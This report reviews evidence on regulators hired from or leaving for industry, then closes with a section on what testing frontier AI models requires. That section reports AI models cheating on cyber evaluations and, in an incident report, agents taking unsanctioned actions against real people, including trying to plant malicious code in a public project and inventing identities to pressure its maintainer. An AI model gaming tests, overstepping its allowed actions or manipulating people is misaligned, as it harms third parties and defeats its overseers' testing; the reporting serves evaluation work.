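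Examiners' strictness may change along with their numbers. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites people familiar with the division who said that some examiners took the new policies to mean they should not be tough, and that superiors had sidelined others after banks complained to Bowman. If these anonymous accounts are right, the studies of rotation imply more lending for now, but slower recognition of losses and later closures in the next downturn. Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) covered a speech in which Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, warned that weaker supervision often comes before financial crises.

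Banks' own reports will not quickly show what supervision gains from experienced examiners. The FDIC's inspector general described the industry in late 2025 as generally healthy, with solid capital and fewer problem banks. The thrifts that the Little Rock office had supervised also reported rising capital in the two years after it moved.

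## Regulators who came from the industry they oversee

Most studies comparing regulators from industry with their colleagues look at senior officials, whose careers are public. Several found that officials from industry were friendlier to it, although one of the main results weakened when the paper was revised. But a recent American study found that officials who had moved between industry and government were stricter.

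### Former bankers on the boards of European supervisors

Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues collected the CVs of 185 executives who ran 13 national bank supervisors in ten European countries between 2002 and 2019 for *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (2023). Of the 153 people appointed in those years, 38.6% had worked in finance and 24.2% had been managers there. The lower figure is the better measure of ties to the industry, because the higher one includes anyone who spent a year at a bank after university. Countries differed widely. In Spain and Sweden, former bank managers made up about half of the executives with management experience, while the Bank of Italy promoted all but one of its executives from within.

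If investors think a new supervisor will go easy on a bank, its shares should rise more than other shares on the day of the announcement. Colonnello and colleagues looked for such rises at 42 listed banks. In 19 cases, the new executive had once worked for a bank that the supervisor oversaw. In those cases, the banks' shares did 0.85 percentage points better than expected over the day of the announcement and the next.

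Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues concluded in 2023 that former bankers were probably more lenient. Their 2026 revision, which has the same title, found that appointing former finance professionals generally had little effect on banks, apart from a brief gain at the appointees' former employers.

| Measure | 2023 draft | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Shares on the day, new executive without finance background | Down 0.2%, weakly significant | Down 0.2%, not significant |
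| Shares on the day, new executive with finance background | No change | No change |
| Shares of the new executive's former employer, over two days | Up 0.85%, significant | Up 0.85%, significant, but gone within a week |
| Shares of that bank's rivals in the same country | Up slightly, not significant | Down, significant |
| Banks' capital ratios when more of the board came from finance | Lower before 2012, no significant link overall | No robust link, though weakly lower with more former finance managers |
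| Banks' growth when more of the board had been finance managers | Faster | No robust link |

Both versions find the same 0.2% fall, but the revision reports it as less certain. Bank shares tend to rise and fall together, so a bad day for ten banks is not ten separate pieces of evidence, and the revision accounts for this. The results on capital and growth changed because the revision compares each bank with itself over time, while the draft mostly compared banks in different countries, which differ in much besides who sits on the supervisor's board. The draft had already reported in a footnote that the results largely disappeared under the stricter comparison.

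Colonnello and colleagues attribute the gain at former employers to closeness rather than skill, mainly because rival banks lost in the revised version, whereas a more competent supervisor should be good or bad for all the banks in a country. This is the most useful test in the study, although it rests on 19 appointments and the result for rivals was different in the draft. Shares also rose more when the new executive had left finance within the past five years. That finding fits either explanation, because contacts and knowledge of the business both go out of date.

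The draft also uses recessions to test whether investors valued skill. Banks let good people go in a recession and supervisors can recruit them, so if investors valued skill, they should have welcomed appointments more in those years. In two of the four comparisons, they reacted less favorably in recessions.

If closeness matters, a promised job is probably not the reason. Of the 41 executives with a finance background who had left office by 2019, only one returned to the same bank. Share prices reflect only investors' expectations of how the new executive would behave, and those may have been wrong.

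### Central bank governors and deregulation

Wirsching (2018), in *The revolving door for political elites*, studied what 165 central bank governors and 392 finance ministers in 32 mostly rich countries did in office between 1973 and 2005. About 30% of the governors and 16% of the ministers had worked in finance before taking office. She measured deregulation with an index from 0 to 1 that rises when a country lifts controls on interest rates, sells state banks or lets new banks enter the market.

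The index rose by an average of 0.016 a year under governors with no finance background and 0.028 a year under governors with one. Over the average term of 6.2 years, that comes to about 0.10 and 0.17, so governors from finance deregulated about 80% more. Wirsching describes the difference as a fivefold increase because she divides the extra deregulation over a whole term by the usual amount for a single year.

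In *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?*, Mishra and Reshef (2019) studied governors around the world from 1970 to 2011 and found three times more deregulation over a term under those with experience in finance. Wirsching cites their work for a similar calculation, so the threefold figure may also compare deregulation over a whole term with deregulation in a single year.

The link Wirsching found is only weakly significant. When a country had two governors in the same year, she assigned the year to the one who served longer. When she assigned it to the first one instead, the link was no longer significant in some versions of the model.

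It is also unclear whether working in finance changed these governors' views, or whether governments that wanted to deregulate chose people who already agreed. A summary by the Paris School of Economics raises the second possibility. Wirsching's Mexican example fits both explanations. Carlos Tello, known as the architect of Mexico's bank nationalisation, was governor of the central bank until 1982. His successor, Miguel Mancera, had worked for the country's largest bank before joining the central bank, and he opposed controls on banking. Mexico later sold its banks back to private owners. Mancera's earlier job may have shaped his opinions, but Mexico also got a new president in 1982, and a president who wanted to reverse the nationalisation would have had good reason to choose him.

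Wirsching controlled for the governing party's politics, recent banking crises and how far a country had already deregulated. None of these controls measures what a prime minister had asked a candidate to do, and she does not claim that her results are causal.

Finance ministers who had worked in finance deregulated no more than other ministers. Wirsching suggests that people lose what they learned in banking over long public careers. Norman Lamont, for example, left the bank Rothschild and spent more than ten years in British government departments and other public bodies before becoming Chancellor. Such a loss would be consistent with the behavior of the SEC's connected examiners, whose leniency faded after several years at the agency. Parties may also choose ministers for reasons that have little to do with banks, which would weaken any selection effect.

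Officials also acquire their outlooks outside industry. In Wirsching's data, a graduate degree from an Ivy League university was associated with more than twice as much extra deregulation as a finance career. Mishra and Reshef found more deregulation under governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, and less under those from the United Nations or the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. A government that excluded former bankers could still appoint a governor who shared their view of regulation.

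Deregulation alone wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture either. Many economists would defend abolishing a cap on interest rates, and the index also includes the quality of bank supervision.

### Firms with a tie to a serving regulator

FREP, the German panel that examined Wirecard's accounts and found no error, let its senior regulators sit on the boards of listed companies while they were in office. Heese (2022), in *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?*, found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after they appointed one to their boards.

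FREP acted less often against companies with a regulator on the board, although their accounts gave more reason for concern. Auditors were more likely to attach reservations to their opinions on these companies, and a standard statistical score was more likely to indicate a raised risk of manipulation. The companies also made more accounting entries that raised profits in ways their business did not explain. It is therefore unlikely that FREP acted less often because the regulators had taught the companies to keep better accounts. The appointments need not have made the accounts worse, since a company that planned to stretch its accounts may have sought out a regulator for its board.

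FREP was also small, with 15 examiner posts, a president and a vice-president at the end of 2019, according to a German government answer published by the Bundestag (2020). An examiner who found a problem at a company with a FREP member on its board could therefore have been accusing a close colleague.

These regulators had a current position at the company, which gives a much stronger motive than a past job. An agency can forbid outside board seats without changing whom it hires, so Heese's result is a stronger argument against divided loyalties than against hiring practitioners.

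Katic found a similar pattern at the US Department of Agriculture, which approves genetically modified seeds. Between 1995 and 2010, seed companies with a revolving-door tie to a regulator got more favourable treatment, such as quicker approvals, while the regulator was at the department. The advantage disappeared once a regulator moved to the company. Katic concludes that companies benefited from regulators' influence in office, not from their expertise afterwards.

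Companies with poor regulatory records were more likely to form these ties, and some might have improved without them. A regulator who knows the technology may also need less time to judge a sound application, so the speed of approval alone can't show whether the department approved seeds it should have rejected.

### Lawyers who come from defence firms

Lawyers can bring an industry's outlook too. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) traced the careers of the SEC's division directors. Until the early 1980s, the agency nearly always promoted them from its own staff. From the late 1990s, it increasingly recruited them from the private sector. Cox and Thomas call the change disquieting, but appointment records alone can't show whether directors from the private sector were more lenient.

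In *The Non-Revolving Door*, Platt studied the lawyers who manage SEC enforcement. Some US law firms sue companies on behalf of investors, and others defend the companies. SEC enforcement resembles the investors' side because both try to prove that a company misled the market, and Platt reports that the top investors' firms pay well enough to compete. Yet none of the enforcement division's senior or middle managers had worked for investors, while the overwhelming majority had worked for defence firms. The leading investors' firms had nobody with recent SEC experience doing their usual work.

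Platt suggests that SEC lawyers may have absorbed the defence bar's low opinion of investors' lawsuits. Another possible explanation is that defence firms hire SEC lawyers for their contacts, which are less useful to a firm that sues companies. Defence firms may also employ more lawyers, which could explain why a majority came from them but is a less convincing explanation for the complete absence of investors' lawyers. The study does not test whether managers with a different background would bring more or better cases.

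These managers are lawyers by training, but their old firms served the industry directly, so they are also practitioners. Evidence about them therefore doesn't show that a legal generalist who has never worked for a bank or its advisers will come to think like one. Miller and Curry (2026) provide more relevant evidence from US federal prosecutors, who can handle corporate crime without ever having worked for a company. Prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. They may have wanted to please future employers, or prosecutors who sympathise with companies may be more inclined to become their defence lawyers.

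### Do people from industry bring skill?

Defenders of the revolving door reply that practitioners know things an agency needs. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct support. It traces the careers of senior US federal regulators and finds that those who moved between the public and private sectors issued more regulation, though not more deregulation, than colleagues who had not. These regulators also enforced the rules more strictly and managed more complex ones.

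This is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry experience generally makes officials lenient. But agencies may give the hardest subjects to their most able staff, whom companies also want to hire. The group also includes officials who moved to industry after leaving government. They could have been strict to impress employers, as Che's model suggests, rather than because of anything they learned in earlier industry jobs.

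The SEC's regional offices also provide some support, since they opened more investigations under directors with financial experience. Katic's other evidence, which covers everyone who served as a commissioner at 17 US agencies between 1887 and 2000, supports the idea that agencies hire from industry partly to learn how to regulate better. It doesn't show whether those hires actually improve regulation.

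*Why 'revolving door' in top financial sector jobs* (King's College London, 2021) reports a study that complicates the claim about skill. Adam Chalmers, Robyn Klingler-Vidra and two co-authors examined the careers of 192 senior regulators at the EU's three financial agencies. About 85% had moved between the public and private sectors at least once, and about 40% at least twice. The repeat movers were less likely to have done financial work itself and more likely to have been lawyers, advisers or public affairs staff.

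The researchers find this reassuring, because these people bring broad experience of policy and are not traders who might favour old colleagues. But it also means that many of them lack the knowledge people usually want from practitioners. Someone who spent five years in a bank's public affairs department knows how banks argue with regulators, which is useful, but she may be no better than a career official at spotting a mispriced bond. If her old job was to persuade regulators, she could also be more practised in the industry's arguments than a trader. The study describes careers and did not measure how these people regulated.

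### From senior appointments to working examiners

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) object in *Leave the Door Open?* that the debate treats the revolving door as a single practice. This matters here because most of the evidence on people coming from industry concerns governors, board members and directors, while regulators hire mostly for much lower posts.

Governments often choose senior officials for their opinions, but they don't hire examiners to deregulate banks, so part of the difference between governors with and without a finance background probably wouldn't appear among examiners. Senior officials also have more freedom to act on their views. Cox and Thomas point out that SEC staff work together and that several layers of managers review their work, which makes it hard for one person to do a company a favour. Directors decide which subjects the division pursues, and fewer people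 can correct them.

However, a manager who reviews an examiner's letter can check the questions in it but may not notice one the examiner never asked. The SEC's connected examiners caught fewer errors even though managers reviewed their letters. Toynbee and her co-authors compared colleagues with similar careers, which isn't possible for a central bank governor, who has only one country to regulate.

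The evidence on examiners is firmer, but it concerns ties to a single audit firm, while the studies of governors concern ties to the industry as a whole. Neither supports a general rule against hiring from industry. For senior posts, a candidate's goals and the other members of the board probably matter more than the candidate's past employer.

### Recusal rules for people who join a regulator

Cooling-off periods commonly require new staff to recuse themselves from certain decisions, but Kubic and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how long these periods should last or what they should cover. Their results suggest that a year is too short and that the rules should also cover the clients of a former employer.

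According to NACD's *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door*, accountants who join the SEC from an audit firm must first cut their financial ties to it. This removes any financial stake in the firm's success but does not address their habits or loyalties.

Recusal is much more disruptive at the top of an agency than among examiners, who can swap files. Mary Jo White had to withdraw from more than four dozen enforcement cases in her first two years as chair of the SEC because they involved her old law firm, her former clients or her husband's firm. Cox and Thomas cite reporting that this delayed some settlements and in at least one case made a lighter punishment possible. The SEC has five commissioners, so when its chair steps aside the other four can tie.

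Recusal works only for decisions about particular firms. A governor who used to work at a bank can sit out decisions about that bank but not every decision about banking. The deregulation that Wirsching measured came from general rules, which recusal would not have covered.

European countries place few limits on moves from banks to supervisors, according to Colonnello and colleagues, although many restrict moves in the other direction. In countries that restricted who could take office, banks' shares reacted less favourably to new appointments. That could mean investors expected less favouritism there, but countries with such rules may also differ in other ways.

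In the United States, recent presidents required political appointees to sign an ethics pledge that limited their work on matters involving former employers and clients. President Trump rescinded the pledge on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to Sludge's *Revolving Door* (2026), and has not replaced it. Campaign Legal Center's *Stopping the Revolving Door* (2026) counted at least 47 former lobbyists serving in or nominated to senior posts by April 2026. It estimates that the pledges of the previous three administrations would have barred or restricted more than 15 of them. The centre campaigns for stricter rules, and its count does not show what these officials have done in office.

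Cox and Thomas suggest pairing directors hired from outside with deputies from the agency's own staff. A deputy without ties to the industry could take over a case when the director has to withdraw. She could also question the director's priorities, which recusal rules don't cover, though she would still report to the director.

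## Regulators who leave for industry, and rules that restrict the move

Officials who have never worked in industry may still hope for a job there. To test the rent-seeking and human-capital hypotheses, researchers usually compare the record in office of officials who later left for industry with that of their colleagues. They have found that SEC trial lawyers who left had been tougher than their colleagues, and that state insurance commissioners who left had been softer.

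### SEC lawyers in court

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, a draft of a paper they published in 2015, traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 196 of them still worked for the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had left for other employers.

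Whether the SEC won or settled a case is a poor measure of toughness, because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean that the SEC pressed hard or that it gave up early. The study used three other measures: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts, but they did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

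The gap was wider for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for this specialisation rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely. Specialist defence firms have more to gain from an SEC lawyer's favours than any other employer, so the fact that these lawyers were tougher is fairly strong evidence against the rent-seeking hypothesis.

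There were exceptions among lawyers who joined specialist firms. Outcomes were weaker for those based in Washington, who had better access to the SEC's senior officials, and for those whose new firms already employed many former SEC lawyers. Both exceptions would make sense if some firms hire for contacts instead of skill. But deHaan and colleagues tried six such comparisons on several outcomes, and the exceptions appeared in only some of them, so chance could have produced one or two.

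Able lawyers might win more and also get better job offers, even if the prospect of a job never made them work harder. The result held after adjustments for law school, experience and the likelihood of leaving, but those are rough measures of ability. If the prospect of a job makes lawyers work harder, a ban on leaving would weaken enforcement by the existing staff. If ability explains the result, the ban would instead weaken enforcement by making able lawyers harder to recruit.

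deHaan and colleagues also checked lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms, and found no systematic difference in their results. That is one of the few direct tests of hiring from industry among working staff, though it covers only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case.

The study's largest gap is that it omits cases the SEC never brought. Suppose a lawyer investigates ten companies, drops the two that are clients of a firm she hopes to join, and wins large damages from the other eight. She would count as tough by the study's measure. The SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates and then leaves alone. The researchers also could not identify the lawyers on the SEC's administrative cases, which do not go through the courts.

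As a partial check, they looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. A lawyer who wanted to do a favour in such a case would have had to go easy on the charges instead, and they found no sign of this. The result is reassuring about famous cases, but it doesn't cover obscure ones, which a lawyer could drop most safely.

### Bank regulators and the heads of agencies

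Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) used the careers of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators to study when people leave, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banking regulation and the revolving door* (2014). More people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was heavy, though significantly fewer left than joined. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should instead leave for banks at such times, as Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Fed's research blog, explains.

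Lucca and colleagues conclude that people join regulators to learn skills that banks will later pay for, and that those skills are worth most when enforcement is intense. But they compare flows of workers between regulators and banks across states and periods, which doesn't show that the people who left had been strict. Banks under pressure may need more staff who know the rules, and may hire lenient regulators along with strict ones.

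*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), an earlier draft of the study that found stricter enforcement under officials who had moved between sectors, covers about 500 people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. When the head of an agency had worked in the private sector both before and after the post, the agency took 53% more enforcement actions a year and imposed nearly six times as much in penalties. These figures come from comparing heads of the same agency, so they can't be explained by some agencies always fining more heavily than others.

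The draft credits each penalty to whoever ran the agency when it was imposed, although a predecessor may have opened the case. The comparison group also includes people who worked in industry only before or only after the post, which makes the contrast less clear. The rules that these officials oversaw were also 45–60% more likely to be more complex than average. That fits Zheng's suggestion that officials create work for themselves as future advisers.

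### Insurance commissioners

Each American state has a commissioner who checks whether insurers can pay their customers' claims. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, collected the career histories of 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 38% later worked in the insurance industry, 34% had come from it, and 16% had done both.

The main check is a financial examination, in which auditors visit the insurer and test the figures it has reported. It takes eight months on average, and the insurer pays for it, sometimes millions of dollars. A state should examine each insurer at least once every five years, but the commissioner can order an examination earlier. The commissioner also chooses the team and decides what the insurer must do afterwards.

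Insurance commissioners who later joined the industry carried out 9% fewer examinations a year. They were also 13.6% less likely to order an early examination and responded less when an insurer's capital fell, which suggests they were not just better at spotting which insurers needed examining. When they did examine an insurer, they were 7% less likely to make it correct its accounts. This gap was larger for big insurers, which were the most likely future employers, and these commissioners did not make up for it with other penalties.

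Tenekedjieva also links this leniency to the 2008 financial crisis. Two other researchers had estimated that life insurers overvalued their bonds that year, and so overstated their capital by $9 billion to $18 billion, or about 30%. The overstatement was about a third larger in states whose commissioners later joined the industry, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 10%. But the comparison covers only about 40 states at one point in time, so it is less reliable than the results on examinations. She also estimates that customers overpay by up to $27 billion a year, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that fewer corrections lead to better credit ratings, and that better ratings lead to more sales.

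Between 2000 and 2017, twelve states changed their cooling-off laws, which apply to state employees in general. Where the laws became stricter, commissioners who went on to industry jobs examined insurers more often and required more corrections. Tenekedjieva takes this as evidence that the prospect of an industry job had made such commissioners lenient, since a law can't change the personality of a commissioner who is already sympathetic to insurers. But a stricter law could change who gets hired, because it makes a former commissioner's contacts less useful. The industry may then mostly hire commissioners for their expertise, and they may have been stricter all along.

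### Why courtroom lawyers and commissioners may differ

Tenekedjieva suggests that her results differ from those on the SEC and bank regulators because states regulate insurance, while federal agencies regulate most of the rest of finance. State examiners were also more lenient than federal ones when the two took turns at the same banks. But the level of government can't be the whole explanation. Patent examiners work for the federal government, and a study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, which Duchin and Wang cite, found that these examiners granted more patents, and less-cited ones, to firms that later hired them.

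Favouritism towards future employers seems more likely in decisions that outsiders cannot see than in litigation. By the time a case is in court, the SEC has committed itself publicly, and a judge and the defendant's lawyers can see how well its lawyer performs. A commissioner who never orders an early examination has broken no rule, and outsiders have nothing to review. The federal prosecutors in Miller and Curry's study also had wide discretion over what to charge, and those who later left for private practice were more lenient towards companies.

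The future employer's interests differ too. A law firm does not pay its client's penalty, and heavy enforcement brings it business, so an SEC lawyer can impress a defence firm by beating it. An insurer pays for its own examination and suffers if its credit rating falls. Patent examiners are in a similar position to insurance commissioners, because the firm that might hire them wants the patent. This second explanation does not fit the prosecutors, whose future employers were law firms, so discretion probably matters more than the employer's interests. None of these studies compares officials with the same prospective employers but different amounts of discretion, which would be a better test.

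### Staying just below a pay threshold

Studies of officials who left for industry leave out those who hoped for an industry job but never got one. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found a way to detect that hope while officials are still in government.

American law permanently bars former federal employees from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* describes further limits that apply only to senior staff. One bars them for a year from contacting their old agency on anyone else's behalf, whatever the subject. A former SEC lawyer under this ban can't attend a meeting with SEC staff or write to them about a proposed rule, but she can advise colleagues who do. The one-year ban applies to anyone whose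 basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021.

An employee who earns a few hundred dollars less than the threshold escapes the ban. If many employees want to avoid it, payroll records should show too many salaries just below the threshold and too few just above it, a pattern that economists call bunching. To measure bunching, Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the salary distribution and estimated how many people would have been in each pay band without the threshold.

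Suppose the curve predicts 100 people in every $1,000 band, but the five bands below the threshold hold 160 each and the six bands above it hold 50 each. The 300 extra people below the threshold match the 300 missing above it, so the researchers would infer that the most determined employees gave up $6,000 of salary to avoid the ban, and that half of those who would have earned slightly more than the threshold chose to stay under it.

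The real results were close to this example. Bunching was statistically significant at 33 of 166 federal agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC. The average sacrifice at those 33 agencies was about $6,400. The paper reports that 49% of their staff respond this way, but the method measures only people whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold. Only 4.3% of employees at the 33 agencies were ever paid an amount within the $5,000 range just below the threshold.

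These employees had won nearly 30% more promotions than others at similar pay until they approached the threshold and their promotions slowed, so they were not poor performers stuck below a promotion. Those who left the government were more than twice as likely as other leavers to become lobbyists. At the SEC, which was exempt from the ban until April 2014, bunching below the threshold appeared only after the exemption ended. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found similar behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law tied a one-year contact ban to their pay.

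The existence of bunching is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. An April 2023 version of the paper by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, summarised in the Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), found bunching at 13 agencies and a salary sacrifice of $4,000. By July, their figures were 35 agencies and $11,000.

### Whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient

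Regulators may be lenient to protect a future job, even if they do no one a specific favour. To test for this, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold, before and after the ban began to apply to the agency in 2014. Before the change, lawyers just above and just below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above it, who now faced the ban, brought more cases than those below, including more that involved fraud and more that the defendant contested. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the ban made industry jobs less attractive to these lawyers, and so gave them less reason to be lenient.

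Another explanation is that the two groups were made up of different people after the change. The share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64% before it to 94% after. The few who stayed above the threshold were probably those who cared least about leaving, and they may always have been the keenest to bring cases.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues count the cases that lawyers brought, while deHaan and colleagues, who found future leavers tougher at the same agency, study what happened in cases already before a court. Both results could hold if lawyers who hope to leave bring fewer cases but fight harder in the ones they bring, which would impress a defence firm without angering its clients too often. Counting cases helps account for those never brought, but it can't show whether they should have been brought.

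The paper also reports that agencies with bunching have about 15% fewer rules in force than other agencies. This is weak evidence of leniency, because an agency may need fewer rules for its subject and because the July version put the gap at 51%.

### Longer bans, no bans and closer monitoring

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a model to predict what other policies would do. In the model, an official weighs her government salary against the chance of a private offer. Leniency raises the private salary she can expect, but it may also get her into trouble.

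| Policy | Pay officials give up to avoid the ban | Leniency | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one | Nearly doubles | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | Falls to zero | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| One-year ban, with leniency twice as costly to the official | Halves | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Changing the length of the ban has little effect in the model, because people can avoid it by keeping their salaries below the threshold, and a longer ban gives them more reason to. The paper suggests restrictions that tighten gradually as pay rises, instead of taking effect at a single salary threshold.

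Closer monitoring looks far more powerful, but the assumptions largely produce that result. The model sets the cost of leniency l at ½γl², where γ measures how severely the official suffers for it. If each unit of leniency brings a roughly constant benefit B, the official chooses the l that maximises

Bl − ½γl²,

which is l = B/γ. Doubling γ therefore halves leniency, whatever the payroll records show. A real agency might find it much harder to make leniency twice as costly, particularly when the leniency consists of not opening a case.

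The model also assumes that leniency raises an official's market value, which is what the earlier studies were trying to find out. If toughness raises it instead, as deHaan and colleagues found in court cases, the same equations predict that a longer ban would make officials slightly less tough. The recruitment figures count how many people would work for the government, not how good they are.

### State laws and the cost to recruitment

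By March 2025, 39 states had passed revolving-door laws, according to the Cato Institute. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used differences in when states passed these laws to test their effect on electricity prices, which state commissioners regulate. If commissioners had been favouring utilities in the hope of jobs, prices should have fallen after a law made those jobs harder to take.

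Between 1960 and 1996, prices for households and shops did not change significantly after a law passed. Industrial customers paid 5–9% less for the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. The laws may have had less effect than this, because industrial prices in those states were already an estimated 3–4% lower in the five years before a law, though not significantly. Law and Long suggest that large industrial users gained influence while the utilities lost some, until rising costs forced prices up again.

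Electricity prices are an imprecise measure of favouritism because they depend heavily on fuel costs, margins are thin, and a low price is not always a sign of good regulation. Commissioners have much more direct control over insurance examinations, which may be why Tenekedjieva found an effect of similar laws and Law and Long found so little. Law and Long also average over all commissioners, including those who never wanted an industry job.

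The study found clearer effects on the commissioners' careers. Among 97 who left office between 1994 and 2005, those the law barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less, against an average of 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. The law was meant to limit such moves, but shorter terms mean less supervisory experience. The sample is small, and the study does not measure how good the commissioners were.

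Some other evidence suggests that restrictions could make recruitment harder. Law and Long mention several lawyers who left New York's state government after it tightened its rules in 1987. Among US bank regulators, 88% of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, but only 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The best-educated stayed for the shortest time, and Lucca and colleagues warn that limits on moving could make it harder to attract them. These figures show that agencies already struggle to keep such people, but not how many a ban would deter, since nobody records who decides not to apply.

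Eckstein and colleagues argue that restrictions should depend on context, and the evidence supports this. Cooling-off rules have the most support for officials like insurance commissioners, who can help a future employer by not acting against it. The argument is weaker for trial lawyers, because a ban might remove a reason to do well in court, and the SEC's 2014 change offers only doubtful evidence that a ban would lead them to bring more cases.

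## What a regulator must know to test a frontier AI model

Restricting hires from industry does a regulator little harm if it can find the same knowledge elsewhere. For frontier AI models, whether it can depends on what it takes to run an evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be stopped from doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing these models, published detailed accounts of its evaluations in 2026, including one that went wrong.

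One of them, Zero Energy, tests whether a model can break into the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

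### Choosing the harm

Nobody can test everything a model does, so testers start with the harms they fear most. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute's staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other government experts to identify attacks that could cause serious harm. They list the skills a model would need for each attack and write tests of those skills, some as hard as a professional's work. For crime, they draw on the Home Office and law enforcement. To study how a model might escape human control, they borrow methods that nuclear and aviation engineers use to trace how faults combine into accidents.

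AISI publishes less about its methods in biology and chemistry. In December 2025 it reported that some models beat researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and were making expert laboratory skills accessible to laypeople, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A machine learning specialist can mark a knowledge test, but judging whether someone could do anything dangerous with the right answers takes a biologist.

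People don't need to have worked at an AI company to know these things. Even AISI, which has its own cyber specialists, got outside help with Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and training, so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than poor testing. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on interactive puzzle games, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. R&D World explains that OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

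Hiring people from AI companies could help a regulator get more out of a model, since OpenAI knew how to do this better than the testers did. Access to a company's software could also help, and ARC Prize had access to OpenAI's without hiring anyone. But a company has less reason to share such software when a high score would show that its model can break into networks than when it would be good publicity, so a regulator may need the power to demand the software, and staff who know to ask for it.

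Testers must also decide how long a model may work. AISI has found that fixed limits on computing can make agents, especially newer ones, look less able than they are. In Zero Energy, the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have counted as failures, and that model would have seemed much less dangerous than its successor.

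Automated tests are quick but often underestimate what a model can do. AISI therefore also uses expert probing, in which teams of cyber security and AI specialists work with a model by hand to see how little help it needs to finish a task. Working alone, a security expert might not know that a different prompt would rescue a failed attempt, and an AI specialist might not realise that the attempt was one easy step from success.

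### Building the agent's tools and tasks

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. Testers write or choose that software. If the software cuts off a long reply or loses the record of earlier steps, the model may fail a task it could have done. Preventing this is ordinary software engineering. AISI has published its testing framework, Inspect, so outsiders can practise with the same tools.

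The task can also be faulty, and the score may not reveal it. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A setup mistake had made one of them impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating and checked it against cases that staff had identified by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

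A tester who looks only at scores may credit a model with a skill when it cheated, or conclude that it lacks a skill when the task was broken. To avoid these errors, testers need to check reported results against the underlying records, which the SEC's examiners failed to do with Madoff.

### Securing the test environment

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff were comparing seven models on two simulated networks, over 122 runs. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to put pressure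 on its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. General security monitoring caught it, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. In some runs, an error in the instructions led agents to treat the task as impossible within its limits when it was not. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, since an agent with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

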